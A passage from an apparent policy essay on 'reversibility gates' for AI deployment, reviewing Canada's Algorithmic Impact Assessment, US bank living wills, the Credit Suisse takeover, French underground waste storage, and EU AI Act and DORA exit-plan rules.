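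Very large penalties also deter honest developers. If inspectors mistake an honest error for fraud 2% of the time, a $2 billion penalty costs an honest developer an expected $40 million, which might keep a useful product off the market. The regulator should reserve the heavy penalty for concealment it can prove, such as leaving failed drills out of the record, moving nurses to a hospital the night before an inspection, or hiding a discount for closing triage posts. A developer that finds its own error and reports it before the next drill should pay much less than one that waits for inspectors to find it. Otherwise, developers will have a good reason to stop looking for their own errors.

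## What happened where reversibility was already a condition of approval

Before Canadian government departments put an automated decision system into use, they have to grade how reversible the effects of its decisions would be. US and Swiss regulators have imposed stricter rules on banks, and French authorities have imposed them on underground waste stores. Some of these rules are old enough that someone has needed the reversal they were meant to ensure.

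### Canada's impact assessment

The Canadian rules cover systems that make or support administrative decisions about the public, such as whether to grant a work permit. The department that wants the system fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, lists 65 questions about risk, worth at most 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth at most 77. The system's share of the 169 points puts it on one of four levels.

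| Level | Share of points | Typical effects of a decision | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Publish a general explanation |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Notify the public and consult one expert reviewer |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision, and the department's head approves the system |
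| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | As Level III, but with two reviewers and approval from the Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended. The directive does not forbid automation at any level, even for decisions with irreversible effects. A high score only adds conditions, although the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, could refuse to approve a Level IV system.

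A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of the 77, can deduct 15% from its risk score. For a system that scores 90, or 53% of the maximum, the deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%. This moves the system from Level III to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Departments earn some mitigation points for providing ways to appeal or override a decision, but they also earn points for consultation, good records and privacy, which do not make a wrong decision easier to undo.

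If officials don't know the answer to a question, the guide tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that never checked whether its decisions could be reversed therefore gets the same score as one that checked and found they could. This is tolerable at the design stage, when nobody knows much, but departments repeat the assessment just before launch with the same instruction. A reversibility gate should score an unknown answer at launch as the worst answer, because otherwise developers will have an incentive not to find out.

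### The weight of the reversibility question

The exact wording appears in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Departments rate the impacts of a decision as reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. In the tool's public source code, each answer's label includes its points, so "item1-3" is the first answer and scores three.

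In completed assessments, "reversible" scores 1. The reversibility question has four answers, and so does the next question, about how long the effects will last, where the first two answers score 1 and 2. If the reversibility answers rise in the same steps, "irreversible" would score 4, three points more than "reversible". That difference is less than 2% of the current total. In the same assessments, connecting the system to other IT systems and using data from several sources each added four points. An otherwise low-risk system could make irreversible decisions and stay on Level I, even though the directive describes each level by how reversible its decisions are.

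The reversibility question also concerns the decision, not the system. In its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), IRCC, Canada's immigration department, assessed two tools that sort work-permit applications and approve the eligibility of routine ones. Officers still make every final decision, and the tools cannot refuse anybody. IRCC marked the effects as reversible because refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. The tools scored 52 and were rated Level II.

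Those are fair reasons to think that most refusals can be corrected, although an applicant who wins in court may have lost months of wages. They don't show whether IRCC could process applications without the tools. If it had dismissed every officer who used to handle routine cases, applicants could still have reapplied, and the answer would still have scored 1. IRCC came closer to describing its dependence on the tools in another answer, which added two points. There it said that without them it could not deliver the service "in a timely or efficient manner".

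The 2025 wording includes a more useful question that does not appear in the older completed assessments. Departments must state whether a non-automated alternative is planned and available in case the system is down for an extended period. The answer is yes or no, and officials can answer yes without first running a drill.

The 2023 directive went further for Levels III and IV by requiring departments to have continuity plans. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explain in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that these plans were also meant for cases where officials decide to suspend a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, left the requirement out. Under that draft, a department could report on the questionnaire that it had no fallback, and the directive itself would not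 require it to arrange one.

### Two similar systems on different levels

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that predicts whether recalculating an old unemployment-benefit claim would change the payment. The department closes the claims it expects to stay the same so that officers can concentrate on the others. This model scored 27 points and was rated Level II. The department later assessed a similar model, which scored 30 but was rated Level I, so the department did not need a peer review or have to notify claimants.

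The higher score led to the lower level because the department used a newer version of the questionnaire the second time. Kaye reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that officials adjusted the scoring as they added questions, so 30 points was probably a smaller share of a larger total. A regulator that revises a metric should rescore old cases to see which ones cross a threshold only because the metric changed.

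The department marked the effects of both models as reversible. For the first model, it explained that the claims were no longer active and estimated that a wrongly closed claim would cost the claimant a median of $300 and an average of $900. It also reported that about 10% of claims would change and that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If that means 90% of the closed claims were unchanged, closing claims at random would have been just as accurate.

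For the second model, the department pasted the same paragraph about reducing its backlog into six answers, including the ones on reversibility, rights and dignity. The project description contains a better justification. Officers check some closed claims at random and recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. But claimants who don't know that software helped close their claim have little reason to ask. The department can easily repay the money, but only if somebody notices the mistake. The chance that somebody does is $q$ in the option-value formula.

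### Who checks the answers

Expert reviewers must check a department's answers against its documents and settle any discrepancy before they review the system. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department chooses these reviewers and may pay them, though it must treat payment as a possible conflict of interest. Level I systems don't need a review, so a department that scores its system too low can avoid the check that would have found the error.

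Officials can also see how each answer affects the result. In an older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* questionnaire, they could check the score and start again as often as they liked, and their answers stayed on their own computers. This helps teams plan safeguards early, but it would also help them find answers that produce a lower level.

Enforcement has been light. When Bitar and colleagues reviewed the directive, departments had published five assessments and the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone. Kaye reports that departments had published 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them about immigration systems. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge, told Kaye that the assessments had improved but were still uneven, and were better when lawyers and subject specialists worked on them with technical staff.

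*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the government's first public register of AI systems, which lists 409 systems in 42 organisations. Comparing that number with the 22 assessments does not prove that departments broke the rules, because 44% of the registered systems were still in development and many others don't make decisions about the public. But the register entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its failures, and a fallback would depend on that knowledge. The paper also found that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems. Departments would not notice this shared dependence by assessing their own systems one at a time.

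None of these reviews describes a department that had to withdraw a system. The Canadian record is therefore good evidence of how officials grade reversibility when they assess their own work, but it contains almost no evidence of whether the grades are right.

### Plans for winding up a bank

Banking regulators apply a test much closer to a reversibility gate. They ask whether a large bank could disappear without stopping the payments, deposits and trades that other people rely on. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest US banks have had to write plans for their own orderly bankruptcy, known as living wills. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) judge these plans. If both agencies find a plan inadequate and the bank fails to fix it, they can raise its capital requirements or restrict its growth. If the problem persists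 for another two years, they can order the bank to sell parts of its business.

In August 2014, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC criticised the plans of eleven banks. The banks had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave in a crisis, and had not simplified their businesses enough to make failure manageable. The FDIC found the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join that formal finding, so the deadline and penalties in the law did not apply.

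The agencies went further in April 2016, when they jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Four of the five fixed their plans by the end of the year. Wells Fargo did not, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They lifted the restrictions in April 2017 after it submitted a better plan.

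The Wells Fargo case is the closest of these examples to a gate that blocks expansion. The bank kept serving its existing customers but could not grow in certain directions, and it produced an acceptable plan within months. The implications for reversibility are less certain, because a bank can improve its written plan faster than it can reorganise.

Large banks also simplified their legal structures and set aside capital and cash for subsidiaries that would need them in a failure. They signed an agreement under which trading partners wait before cancelling derivatives contracts with a failing bank. In June 2024, after more than a decade of reviewing banks' plans for failure, the agencies still found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase planned to unwind their derivatives. None of the largest US banks has failed in that time, so none of the plans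 has been tested in a real failure.

### The plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, one of the eleven banks criticised in 2014, did come close to collapse in March 2023, when customers were withdrawing money so quickly that the bank would soon have run out. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had prepared to use the country's own rules for winding up large banks. It would have taken control of Credit Suisse, wiped out the shareholders and turned the bank's bonds into new shares, giving it fresh capital while it reorganised.

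Instead, over the weekend of 18 and 19 March, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion Swiss francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in additional emergency loans, the government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses, and FINMA wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds.

Critics concluded that the plan had failed the only test that mattered, because officials had spent years preparing it and then would not use it. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued at the time that winding up Credit Suisse would probably have set off an international financial crisis. If she was right, the regulators had accepted a plan that was too dangerous to carry out.

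The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, reached a more favourable conclusion in October 2023. It found that the plan had been a workable alternative and that years of preparation had given the authorities a real choice. On this view, they passed over the plan because they had a better option that weekend. A hospital group with a well-drilled nursing rota might likewise switch to a rival product if one were ready, and that wouldn't show that the nurses were unable to take over.

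Neither side is neutral, since Keller-Sutter was defending a decision she had helped make and the Board had written the international standards behind the plan. The Board also found unsolved problems, including how US securities law would apply when regulators convert a foreign bank's bonds into shares. That legal gap makes it hard to be confident in the plan. Nobody can now answer the decisive question of whether the authorities would have used the plan if UBS had refused to buy. An AI safety board can at least state in advance what would make it unwilling to use its fallback, which would expose some of these doubts before an emergency.

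The takeover also left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two, so no Swiss rival of similar size could rescue UBS. Hospitals that all replaced a failed product with its only competitor would likewise have no fallback if that one failed.

### Waste stored underground

In February 1997, the French authorities licensed the company StocaMine to store hazardous industrial waste in an old potash mine at Wittelsheim, in Alsace. The waste included arsenic, mercury and asbestos, but nothing radioactive. The licence ran for 30 years, and the storage was supposed to be reversible, meaning that the operator could bring the waste back to the surface. This promise helped make the project acceptable to people living nearby.

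The site received its first waste in 1999. In September 2002, a fire broke out underground and burned for weeks, and the site never took waste again. By then it held about 44,000 tonnes. The waste would have been easiest to remove then, but officials, experts and residents spent years disagreeing about whether to remove it. Meanwhile, the salt around the galleries crept inwards, squeezing the containers and making the roof less safe.

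Between 2014 and 2017, crews removed roughly 2,300 tonnes of waste, mainly to get rid of the mercury, but about 95% of the waste stayed. In September 2023, the local prefect authorised the operator to leave it there permanently. A court suspended the sealing work that November, and France's highest administrative court lifted the suspension in February 2024. Opponents fear that water will eventually flood the mine and carry poisons into the Alsace aquifer, an important source of drinking water. Supporters of sealing reply that removal would endanger miners.

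StocaMine did badly on the time-to-withdraw formula mainly because $t_{\text{decide}}$ was long. The delay also made the physical work harder, so the terms of the formula were not independent. The same might be true in a hospital where nurses leave while managers argue. The licence was written as if the store would stay reversible for 30 years. Regular retrieval tests would have shown whether it was becoming less reversible.

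French law sets specific reversibility requirements for Cigéo, a planned repository for the country's most dangerous radioactive waste, about 500 metres down in clay near the village of Bure. An act of 2006 required the repository to be reversible for at least a hundred years. Another, in 2016, defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. The repository must begin with a pilot phase that includes retrieval tests and keeps every package easy to retrieve. The authorities must review reversibility at least every five years, and only parliament can authorise final closure.

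These are close to the parts of a good gate: a definition, a drill, a recheck and a decision-maker other than the operator. But nobody knows whether they will work together, because no waste has gone underground as of December 2026. Andra, the public agency responsible for the project, applied for permission to build in January 2023. The rules also protect future choices for only a limited time. Opponents challenged them on that ground, but France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in October 2023.

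The limit makes sense because an open repository needs people to maintain and guard it for as long as it stays open, and a future society might stop doing so. Sealing the waste gives up the ability to reverse the decision in return for safety that doesn't depend on people looking after the site. A reversibility gate for AI may face the same conflict if the access needed to withdraw or restore a system also gives intruders a way in.

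### Two newer European rules

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to add uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems. When deciding whether to add a use, the Commission has to consider how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. The Commission also has to consider how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out, which is closer to entrenchment than to reversibility.

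The high-risk label imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight but does not prohibit the system. Software for sorting emergency patients is already on the high-risk list, so the hospital assistant's triage function would be covered. But the Commission classifies types of use, so the assistant would have the same label in one hospital as in a thousand, although withdrawing it from a thousand would be far harder.

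The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025, requires a firm to have an exit plan if it relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and allow the firm to move its data and services to another supplier, or bring them in-house, without disrupting its business or harming its customers. The firm must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

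If a bank used an AI model for such a function, this rule would require much of what a reversibility gate would. The Act also requires firms to consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. But each firm writes and tests its own plan, so many could be counting on the same fallback, like the hospitals that all planned to hire the same agency nurses. No large forced exit under the rule appears to have been made public, so it is too early to judge whether the tests predict how a real exit would go.

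### How AI deployments differ

In most of these cases, the organisation that wanted approval also wrote the evidence for it. Canadian departments score themselves, banks draft their own living wills, and financial firms test their own exits. The strongest improvement came at Wells Fargo, where outsiders read the plan and could stop the bank from expanding. That is only one case, but it is consistent with the complaint that a Canadian department can avoid outside review by giving itself a low score.

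Regulators also approved most of these plans without seeing them tested. It is hard for a bank to rehearse its own failure, because customers who heard about it might withdraw their money. AI developers have less of an excuse, because a hospital can turn off an AI system on one ward and see how staff manage without it. Regulators could not test Credit Suisse's plan this way before March 2023. However, a central bank can lend billions of francs over a weekend, while triage nurses take much longer to train, so a hospital would be harder to rescue.

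The drums of arsenic waste at Wittelsheim were too difficult to remove even though nobody had reorganised their job around them. With an AI system there is a further obstacle, because people who rely on it will often oppose its withdrawal. AI systems also change much faster than mines. Engineers can measure how quickly salt closes a gallery, and a review every five years may suit a repository designed to stay open for a century. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after launching it, so a review at five years would have come too late.
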